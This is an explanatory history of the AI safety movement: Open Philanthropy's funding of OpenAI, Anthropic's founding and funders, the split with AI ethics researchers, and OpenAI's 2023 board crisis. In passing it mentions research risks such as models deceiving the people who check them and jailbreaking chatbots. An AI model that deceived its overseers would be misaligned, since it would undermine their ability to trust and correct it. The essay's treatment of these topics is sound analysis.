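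The announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Karnofsky therefore knew more than most funders about the people he was supporting, and had more reason to think well of them. That August, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some had unnecessarily infringed on people's privacy.

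The blogger Ben Hoffman (not the OpenAI donor Reid Hoffman) thought the grant was a mistake. OpenAI had announced $1 billion in commitments, so $30 million was only 3% of its expected funds. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that OpenAI must have wanted the approval of a leading AI safety funder rather than the money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. MIRI had received $500,000 in 2016. Later in 2017 it received $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017), an eighth of OpenAI's grant.

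One commenter replied that OpenAI might have had far less than $1 billion in the bank, and later figures support this. If the nonprofit raised about $135 million in total, Open Philanthropy's grant was roughly 22% of it, which makes the grant harder to dismiss as a formality. Hoffman pointed out in his answer that this also makes the grant look worse to anyone who thought OpenAI was dangerous.

Another commenter, a friend of someone closely involved in the deal, thought the criticism came from hurt feelings. In the commenter's view, people who had worried about AI before it was fashionable had suffered socially for it, and now the money was going to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem a few years earlier. The commenter added that the newcomers might still do the job better.

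Defenders of the grant have since argued that OpenAI already existed and would simply have raised money from investors sooner. A critic answered that research depends on luck, and compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investments. With $105 million, OpenAI's chance of at least one success would be

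1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵ ≈ 65%,

and with another $30 million it would be

1 − 0.99¹³⁵ ≈ 74%.

With these invented odds, the grant added nine percentage points. It would have added almost nothing if OpenAI could have drawn on the rest of the promised billion, so the grant's effect depends on how firm those promises were.

There is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, told him that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that Karnofsky tried to use Open Philanthropy's money to influence a major decision. If so, he failed, because OpenAI created its capped-profit company eighteen months later, while he was on the board.

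Karnofsky defended the grant in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He said the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time and that OpenAI had set some important precedents. He agreed that faster AI progress was bad in that it left less time to prepare, but did not think this was the only consideration.

According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Holden Karnofsky resigned from the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start a competitor. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board that September and was still a member during the 2023 crisis.

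### The 2018 Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's Charter on 2 April 2018, a week before publishing it. The Charter has a mission statement and four sections, and each closely resembles an idea from the older futurist and transhumanist networks.

| Part of the Charter | Main commitment | Earlier version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | AGI should benefit "all of humanity" | The last Asilomar principle, on superintelligence |
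| Broadly distributed benefits | Avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Bostrom's worry about who controls the first superintelligence |
| Long-term safety | Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | Warnings from Bostrom and at Asilomar about races |
| Technical leadership | Stay at the "cutting edge" of AI capabilities | Legg's argument with Yudkowsky in 2008 |
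| Cooperative orientation | Publish less AI research over time and share more on safety | Alexander's and Bostrom's objections to openness |

OpenAI's mission depends on how AGI is defined. The draft of its charter described systems that outperform people at most economically valuable "creative" work, and the published version dropped "creative". The term AGI came from Legg and Goertzel, but the charter's definition is closer to Gubrud's 1997 definition, which was also about replacing human workers.

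In its charter's section on benefits, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Lawyers normally use "fiduciary duty" for duties to particular people, such as shareholders. The founders had little need of Bostrom's ideas for this section, because they had spent the previous summer arguing about whether Musk might become a dictator.

The Charter's most unusual promise is to stop competing. In a close race, each team has a reason to skip tests, and if one team withdraws, the leader can slow down. OpenAI said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But the rival has to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and under the Charter OpenAI decides whether it meets those conditions. If OpenAI considers the leader careless, its fear of unsafe AI becomes a reason to race harder.

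In the next section, OpenAI rejects MIRI's approach, saying that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it must therefore build advanced systems. Legg had argued much the same against Yudkowsky in 2008, but this conclusion would have suited anyone who wanted to build AGI, so the similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI's founders learned the argument from Legg.

The passage on publishing is the most likely to reflect real influence. In it, OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its publication of research but make sharing safety work more important, a distinction close to Bostrom's. The emails also show that Sutskever read Alexander's objection and accepted part of it. In January 2016 OpenAI had no products to protect, so it lacked a common commercial reason for keeping research secret. However, Sutskever may have held this view before he read the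 essay.

### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

At OpenAI, Dario Amodei helped lead work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, large neural networks that learn to predict the next word in a text. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and others published a study of how such models improve. They found that ten times as much computing power, used well, reduced a model's prediction error by about 11%, and that this held over a very wide range of sizes. Progress therefore depended more on money for computing power than on new ideas.

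Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said that his group believed in both making models larger and working on safety from the start, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. He has denied the common assumption that they left in protest against OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion. This is a founder's account of a split with a competitor, but it is consistent with the group going on to build larger models.

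Anthropic set out its case for doing so in an essay on its views about safety in March 2023:

1. Very powerful AI may arrive soon, whatever any single company does.
2. Some dangers, such as a model that deceives the people checking it, may appear only in very capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.
3. Some safety methods also need capable models, for example to criticise another model's answers.
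4. A company with leading models can influence its competitors' habits and governments' rules.

Legg had made a version of the second point in 2008. In 2013, Yudkowsky had told Amodei he objected to building a whole machine from neural networks that nobody fully understood, which is roughly what Anthropic later set out to do.

The second and third points are strong reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but weaker reasons to start another company that trains and sells them. Researchers could in principle study other companies' models, though those companies might refuse access. The case for a new company therefore depends mostly on the fourth point.

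### Who paid for Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt also invested. Tallinn had discussed the danger of AGI on the phone with Karnofsky and Amodei ten years earlier. By the time of the funding round, Amodei was running Anthropic and Karnofsky was married to its president. Karnofsky later joined the company, as 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer* notes.

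Amodei's group had helped build GPT-3 and could probably have raised money from ordinary investors, but those investors might have pushed harder for products. The network at least gave Anthropic a first round led by someone who had worried about AGI for more than a decade.

Anthropic raised $580 million in its second funding round, in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from companies belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His companies had then supplied roughly 71% of the $704 million Anthropic had raised in total. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist who said he had become rich in order to give his money away. His foundation's Future Fund, led by Nick Beckstead, also made grants for AI safety.

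FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. It had secretly used its customers' deposits, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In 2024 the bankruptcy team sold FTX's Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid, to help repay customers and other creditors. Investors from Abu Dhabi bought the largest block. Anthropic kept the cash it had raised, but AI safety organisations that had counted on grants from the Future Fund lost them.

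Amodei has said that Bankman-Fried seemed interested in safety, but that doubts about him led Anthropic to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. FTX's investment paid for a great deal of computing power, but there is no sign that it gave Bankman-Fried a say in how Anthropic used it.

### Did safety advocates speed up the race?

In 2017 Hoffman had already argued that people who wanted to prevent a disaster were funding work that brought it closer. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI was turning DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race in which both sides would be tempted to skip safety work. If the research did not lead there, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI. Hoffman had asked many people in the field, and none would defend the original plan for OpenAI as their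 own opinion.

The next five years strengthened his argument. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to follow their own vision. Each group thought it would be more careful than the company ahead of it, but also gave that company another competitor.

Safety research also made the products better. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published a way to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network learns to score clips so that the scores match the person's choices. If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the network predicts that the person will choose A with probability

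1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73%.

The system then practises to raise its score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices.

Their method addressed a problem that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had worried about for years: how to give a machine a goal that nobody can specify. It was also commercially valuable. In early 2022 OpenAI reported using it to make language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November, and Google and others rushed to respond.

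Christiano has defended this work by arguing that other engineers would soon have done something similar, and that researchers had to get the simple method working before they could study where it fails. The first claim is plausible, because a company selling a chatbot has a reason to make it helpful. But even a small delay would have given safety researchers more time, which many of them considered their scarcest resource.

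A broader reply is that the race had other causes. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT, in 2017, and chip makers were already producing faster processors every year for their own reasons. But Google also had the computers and money to build a product like ChatGPT, and it did not release one first. OpenAI's willingness to bet on larger models and release them seems to have mattered, at least to the timing of the race.

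Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because it feared starting an AI race. Its defenders can point to this decision as a sign of restraint, and it is good evidence that a company's founders can affect what it does. But OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic's caution caused little delay and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

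Tallinn, who had funded both sides of this argument, later said that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that Anthropic was also a case of proliferation.

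## 2018–2025: future catastrophe and present harm compete for staff, money and attention

While safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI prepared for AI systems that did not yet exist, other researchers were testing products already on sale. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published an audit of three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

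IBM and Microsoft, which made two of the programs, soon released better versions. A second audit suggests that the publicity mattered, though they might have done so anyway. All three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates, while Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women.

Work of this kind belongs to AI ethics, and few researchers in that field came through the futurist networks. By 2018, ethics researchers also worked at large technology companies and had changed products there.

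### Google and Timnit Gebru

Google hired Gebru in 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In autumn 2020 they wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others on the dangers of ever larger language models. They warned that training such models uses a lot of energy, that text from the internet contains its writers' prejudices, and that people would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine.

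Managers told Gebru in November to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru and Google disagree about most of what followed.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, wrote to staff that the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks. He said the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. In his account, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her the names of everyone who had commented on the paper. Google refused and accepted her resignation.

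Gebru said she had never resigned. She had offered to take her name off the paper if managers explained who had objected and how they had decided. If they wouldn't, she would agree a leaving date after her holiday. On 2 December, while she was away, Google told her she was leaving immediately. It also complained about an email in which she had urged colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity efforts. Members of her team said Google often approved papers at a day's notice.

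Google chose the date of Gebru's departure without her agreement, so "dismissal" seems the fairer word. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying she had copied confidential files. She had been searching her email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. That May, however, Google announced plans to double its responsible AI research staff to 200.

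Neither side's account mentions existential risk. Gebru's paper criticised a technology that Google was using and wanted to use more. Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the power and wealth of a small group of industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. Gebru's case fits that argument better than it fits a contest between two kinds of risk, although her paper did appear in March 2021.

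### Who lost their teams

Several other companies cut their ethics staff over the next three years.

| Company | Staff working on present harms | Long-term safety team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter | Musk dismissed nearly all of the machine-learning ethics team in November 2022 | None |
| Microsoft | Cut its Ethics and Society team from about 30 people to 7 in 2022 and closed it in March 2023 | None of note |
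| Meta | Closed one responsibility team in 2022 and split up another in 2023 | None of note |
| Google | Dismissed both leaders of Ethical AI, then announced an expansion | DeepMind's |
| OpenAI | Spread the work across policy and product teams | Superalignment, 2023–2024 |
| Anthropic | Set up a Societal Impacts team, which has tested its chatbot for discrimination | Several, from the start |

The deepest cuts to teams working on present harms came at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta, which had no long-term safety team that stood to gain. This suggests that the companies were not moving money from present harms to future catastrophe. A Microsoft executive told the Ethics and Society team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to a recording obtained by the newsletter Platformer. Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI and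 said it was still investing in the subject.

Musk is the closest example of someone who valued work on future catastrophe and not work on present harm, since he had paid for the 2015 grants on AI safety. But he was dismissing about half of Twitter's employees at the time.

OpenAI's long-term safety team eventually fared no better. In July 2023, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, formerly of DeepMind, set up the Superalignment team to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, more than any company had publicly promised an ethics team.

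The promise covered a fixed amount of computing power rather than a continuing share, so it was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023, the team's share was 20. If OpenAI then grew to 400 units, those 20 would be only 5% of the total.

The team may never have received even that amount. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research.

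Product managers got their way at Microsoft and, by Leike's account, at OpenAI. But a safety researcher who fell out with one AI company could join or start another, while an ethics researcher usually had to leave the industry. Leike was leading a similar team at Anthropic before the end of the month. Sutskever founded a company to build safe superintelligence and had raised $1 billion by September. Gebru had needed a year to open an independent research institute, with $3.7 million from foundations. The two ventures aren't directly comparable, because investors expect to profit from a company and not from an institute.

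### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Many AI ethics researchers believe that talk of extinction has drawn attention away from their work. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* describes stories about superintelligence as deliberate political work that turns people's attention from present systems of control towards distant catastrophe. On this view, if society always deals first with the speculative harm from a superintelligence, people who suffer certain harm, such as those a program wrongly rejects for a job, never get justice.

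Some people who warn about threats to humanity's survival have practically confirmed the complaint. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark in 2023 about dangers such as surveillance, he answered that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, asked about the risks Gebru had described, called machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes both remarks as examples of what is wrong with the field.

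Engineers also object that advice from AI ethics can be hard to follow, because a programmer can't tell from a demand for justice what to change in a model. This criticism hardly applies to the 2018 audit, which gave companies an error rate to reduce for a particular group of people.

In a study published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether worry about future catastrophe reduces worry about present harms. They surveyed about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Most were more concerned about present harms throughout. This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. But the study measured public concern, and the two are more likely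 to compete for a company's budget than for a person's concern.

Lawmakers also have limited time, and the word "safety" obscured their choice between addressing present harm and preventing future catastrophe. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem and recommended independent audits. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 aimed mainly to stop AI from causing mass deaths or enormous financial damage. A hiring program that rejects women would be a safety problem under the *Blueprint* but not under SB 1047. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit pictures, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

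### How a community passes on its beliefs

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton offered a partial explanation of why safety researchers had somewhere else to go. "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of deciding what is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography. Ahmed and her colleagues mostly observed what members had written for each other, and grouped it into four sites, which the announcement of a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP also lists.

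- **Forums and career advice.** A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university group, move on to LessWrong, and then consult 80,000 Hours, a charity that has long ranked AI risk among the most important problems to work on. On LessWrong, the votes of established contributors count for more than those of newcomers. 80,000 Hours also advertises jobs, including some at AI companies, so the advice can lead directly to employment.
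- **Forecasting.** On sites such as Metaculus, people estimate when AGI will arrive. They are free to answer that it is a long way off. But a newcomer who sees hundreds of dated predictions learns to think of AGI as a definite event with a date.
- **Research papers.** Members post papers and drafts on the same forums, where future colleagues and employers comment on them. A newcomer picks up which problems matter and which words to use for them.
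- **Prize competitions.** In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of when AGI would come and how likely it was to end in disaster.

The sites reinforce each other. Forecasts of early AGI make a career in safety look urgent, people who take up that career write papers, and prizes bring in people who have not yet chosen a career. Ahmed and her colleagues thought members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations would ensure them lasting influence on public debate. They also worried about a monoculture, in which people rely on trust and reputation and rarely meet anyone who rejects their assumptions.

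Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related argument that researchers who built their own intellectual community escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. University departments move slowly, but their researchers have to satisfy critics they didn't choose.

The Future Fund's prize is some evidence against a monoculture, because it offered a large sum to anyone who could show that the fund's staff were wrong. But the staff wrote the questions, and someone who thought AGI was a meaningless concept would have had trouble entering. The fund collapsed with FTX before it could pay the main prizes.

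The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Most academic fields have their own jargon, job networks and prizes, and AI ethics has its own conferences. Without a similar study of another field, it's hard to tell how unusual the safety community is. The researchers also began with public material, which can't show what members say in private. Ahmed later turned to interviews, and was due to present preliminary findings at UC Santa Cruz (2025). The evidence from the four sites shows a shared vocabulary and a route into jobs, but it doesn't include a company decision that would have gone differently without the community.

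Ahmed has since studied the press. She told UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from the safety field. She also said that philanthropists pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that some of these journalists already share the field's outlook when they arrive.

### Who writes papers with whom

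Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the division between the fields in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They sorted papers in four steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025.
2. They kept the 11,831 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
3. A language model read each title and abstract and discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.
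4. They gave each paper a score, the number of safety keywords divided by the number of keywords of both kinds.

A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scores 3/4. Papers that score 1 count as "pure" safety, those that score 0 as "pure" ethics, and the rest as mixed. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. They also scored each author this way, using all of that author's papers combined.

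They then looked at homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In this case it means the share of collaborations that stay within one field, and they put it at 83.1%. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. Those numbers imply that for every 100 collaborations between the fields there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

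(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83%.

If researchers had ignored the division and the fields were about the same size, the result would have been about 50%. The separation therefore looks large, but the method exaggerates it.

When two people write a paper together, its score counts towards both of their labels. If two authors have two papers each, one of which they wrote together, half of each author's record is the same paper, so they will tend to be assigned to the same field. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose their co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and shared papers, so the check doesn't correct for this overlap.

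The paper also describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which can't be right. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because it would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics at once. The calculation must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one field or the other, which matters because 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) were mixed. The same data could be used to emphasize how many regular contributors use the vocabulary of both fields.

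The keywords have their own bias. "Jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules) and "interpretability" count as safety, while "AI governance" and "misinformation" count as ethics. An engineer who dismisses the idea of superintelligence therefore counts as a safety researcher for making a chatbot harder to trick, and a policy analyst who fears extinction may count as an ethicist for writing about governance.

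Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. They concluded that contact between the fields is fragile, but the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Nearly all of the concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many co-authors, as happens in most sciences.

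Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one person from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. On this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Safety looks like a fairly tight community and ethics a scattered one, which fits Ahmed's account and may help explain why the safety side organised so effectively.

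### What the safety papers are about

Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by main subject. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, with most of the rise after 2023. Safety overtook ethics, which grew from 318 papers to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of each year's total as the conferences almost tripled in size.

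Nearly three-quarters of the safety researchers' conference papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 of 2,182, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with the subjects the field uses to make its case to the public: deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities, biological weapons and ways to control an AI that can't be trusted.

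One reason is that safety researchers often publish such work as company reports or blog posts, which Silva didn't count. Another is probably that the popular subjects are also useful to companies selling chatbots, because customers want a model that follows instructions and resists attack even if they have never heard of existential risk.

Silva mainly wanted to know whether safety research covers racism. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The safety figures are low partly because Silva classed most work on bias in language models as ethics. She therefore also checked each paper's vocabulary, whatever its class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a safety problem. The pattern held even among papers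 showing that filters against toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English, although a safety measure caused that harm.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), a third survey of the literature, compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and emphasized what the fields share. Ethics researchers mostly wrote about injustice and tangible harm, and safety researchers about risks they expected from more capable systems. Both groups worried about transparency, irreproducible results and weak governance.

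They describe four ways the fields deal with each other: trying to discredit the other side, ignoring it, sharing a conference while talking past it, and working on common problems while admitting the disagreements. They favour the last. The ethics papers in their sample came from two academic conferences, whereas most of the safety papers came from a list of laboratories and individual researchers that included OpenAI, Anthropic and MIRI. Some of the contrast may therefore be between universities and laboratories. The two samples are almost equal in size because of how the researchers built them, so they can't show which field is bigger.

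### What companies say and what they spend

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how AI companies talk about safety in 75 documents, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers found the documents by searching for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability".

The companies mentioned nearly every kind of risk, from bias and false information to bioweapons and models that deceive their makers. They spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments, but rarely said who would answer for a particular harm. They welcomed regulation as long as it was light. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic compared its tests to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft.

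By then, some of the older worries had become a routine part of how companies explained AI. Google illustrated badly chosen goals with a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet, similar to the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and a robot barista that throws the cup to deliver coffee as fast as possible.

De and colleagues interpreted the documents without counting how often each risk came up, so their study doesn't show which risk companies stress most. Better evidence comes from AI companies' policies on which dangers would make them hold back a model or add safeguards. According to Silva, these policies concentrate on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most don't include discrimination among these dangers, but Cohere's does, and Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale".

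By 2025, catastrophic risks had overtaken present harms as a priority at AI companies, at least on paper, because company policies allowed only catastrophic risks to delay a product. But the companies wrote these policies themselves and could change them. Discrimination is also already illegal in many countries, so a company may leave it to its lawyers rather than cover it in these policies.

Money would be a better measure, but much less information about it is available. Ahmed told UCLA DataX that the belief that AGI will solve society's problems attracts far more funding than work on everyday harms. She gave no figures, and her comparison seems to include money for building AGI as well as for making it safe. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, cites OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI as a sign of where resources go. The grant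 programme began in 2023 with $10 million.

Grants for work on present harms have sometimes been about as large as those for safety. In 2017, the year Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, Pierre Omidyar, Reid Hoffman and several foundations put $27 million into a fund for AI ethics and governance. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation promised $10 million each for research on fairness. These are only a few announcements, and a full count might well show more money going to safety, which had donors who gave year after year.

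The largest gap in the evidence is spending inside the companies. Between 2018 and 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published no regular figures for how many people or how much computing power they gave to each kind of work. A company can also change its totals by renaming a team, since a researcher who stops a chatbot from insulting people may count as ethics, safety or product development. The two best-known figures are Google's plan for 200 researchers on responsible AI and OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power. They aren't directly comparable, and both were only announced plans.

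## 2023–2026: safety groups and AI companies draw apart

In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, AI companies and the people who feared their work came closer to public agreement than they have since. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Tallinn, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter came out. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no company paused.

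Gebru, Mitchell and Bender, whose paper on language models the letter cited, objected that it focused on the wrong danger. They said the harm came from what companies were already doing, not from imaginary future minds. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the agreement.

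Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the companies, did sign the next appeal, as did Legg, Sutskever and Hinton. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy the year before, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

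The organisers of the 2015 open letter won wide support by not mentioning extinction. The 2023 statement mentioned extinction but proposed no remedy, so people who were building AGI and people who wanted to stop it could both sign. Company leaders showed that they were willing to acknowledge the danger in public, but signing did not commit anyone to act on it.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

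OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, less than six months after he signed the statement. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, so the board had six members, including Altman and Brockman. The other four voted to remove Altman.

| Director | Ties to effective altruism | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helen Toner | Former Open Philanthropy employee; her research centre at Georgetown University started with its money | Left the board |
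| Tasha McCauley | Former trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism | Left the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | None of note | Left the board, and OpenAI six months later |
| Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora | None of note, though he was a director of Moskovitz's software company | Stayed |

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave a fuller explanation in video testimony for Musk's lawsuit in 2026. According to CBS News, she said there was "no single cause" but a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns. McCauley testified that the board had heard about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit's board was really overseeing the company as the stakes for AI safety rose, Piedmont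 Exedra reports.

Altman and Toner also had a personal quarrel. Toner had co-written a research paper that contrasted OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude. Altman then tried to have her removed from the board, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Under cross-examination in May 2026, he denied fostering a culture of lying and called himself honest and trustworthy (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

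A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is compatible with Toner's and McCauley's testimony. No particular product had alarmed them, but safety was why they cared so much about honesty. They thought a board responsible for a dangerous technology needed a chief executive who told it the truth.

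The dismissal needed the votes of four of the six directors, and exactly four supported it. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, while Sutskever and D'Angelo were not effective altruists. The vote would have failed without any one of them, and by Toner's account Sutskever began the effort. People soon described the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists, but nobody knows whether two directors without such ties would have voted differently from Toner and McCauley after hearing the same complaints.

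More than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. During the crisis the board asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and running both, but he declined. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats, as IMD noted, and the new chairman was Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce.

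This weakened safety-minded governance by more than the loss of two directors. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that it could overrule commercial interests. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it could not have stopped the staff from taking their knowledge to Microsoft, where OpenAI's computers already were. It also gave the staff almost no explanation, which made their loyalty to him easier to understand. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's directors, a power similar to the one the board had struggled to use in 2023.

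### Bostrom's institute closes and MIRI calls for a halt

Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute on 16 April 2024. The institute blamed its long conflict with the Faculty of Philosophy, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Bostrom's racist email from the 1990s became public in January 2023, so it can't explain the 2020 freeze, though it may have left him with fewer defenders when the institute closed. Bostrom left Oxford and set up a small research organisation.

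By then much of the institute's work had moved elsewhere. In 2021 its group on the politics of AI had become a separate nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies were also hiring more safety researchers than any philosophy faculty could.

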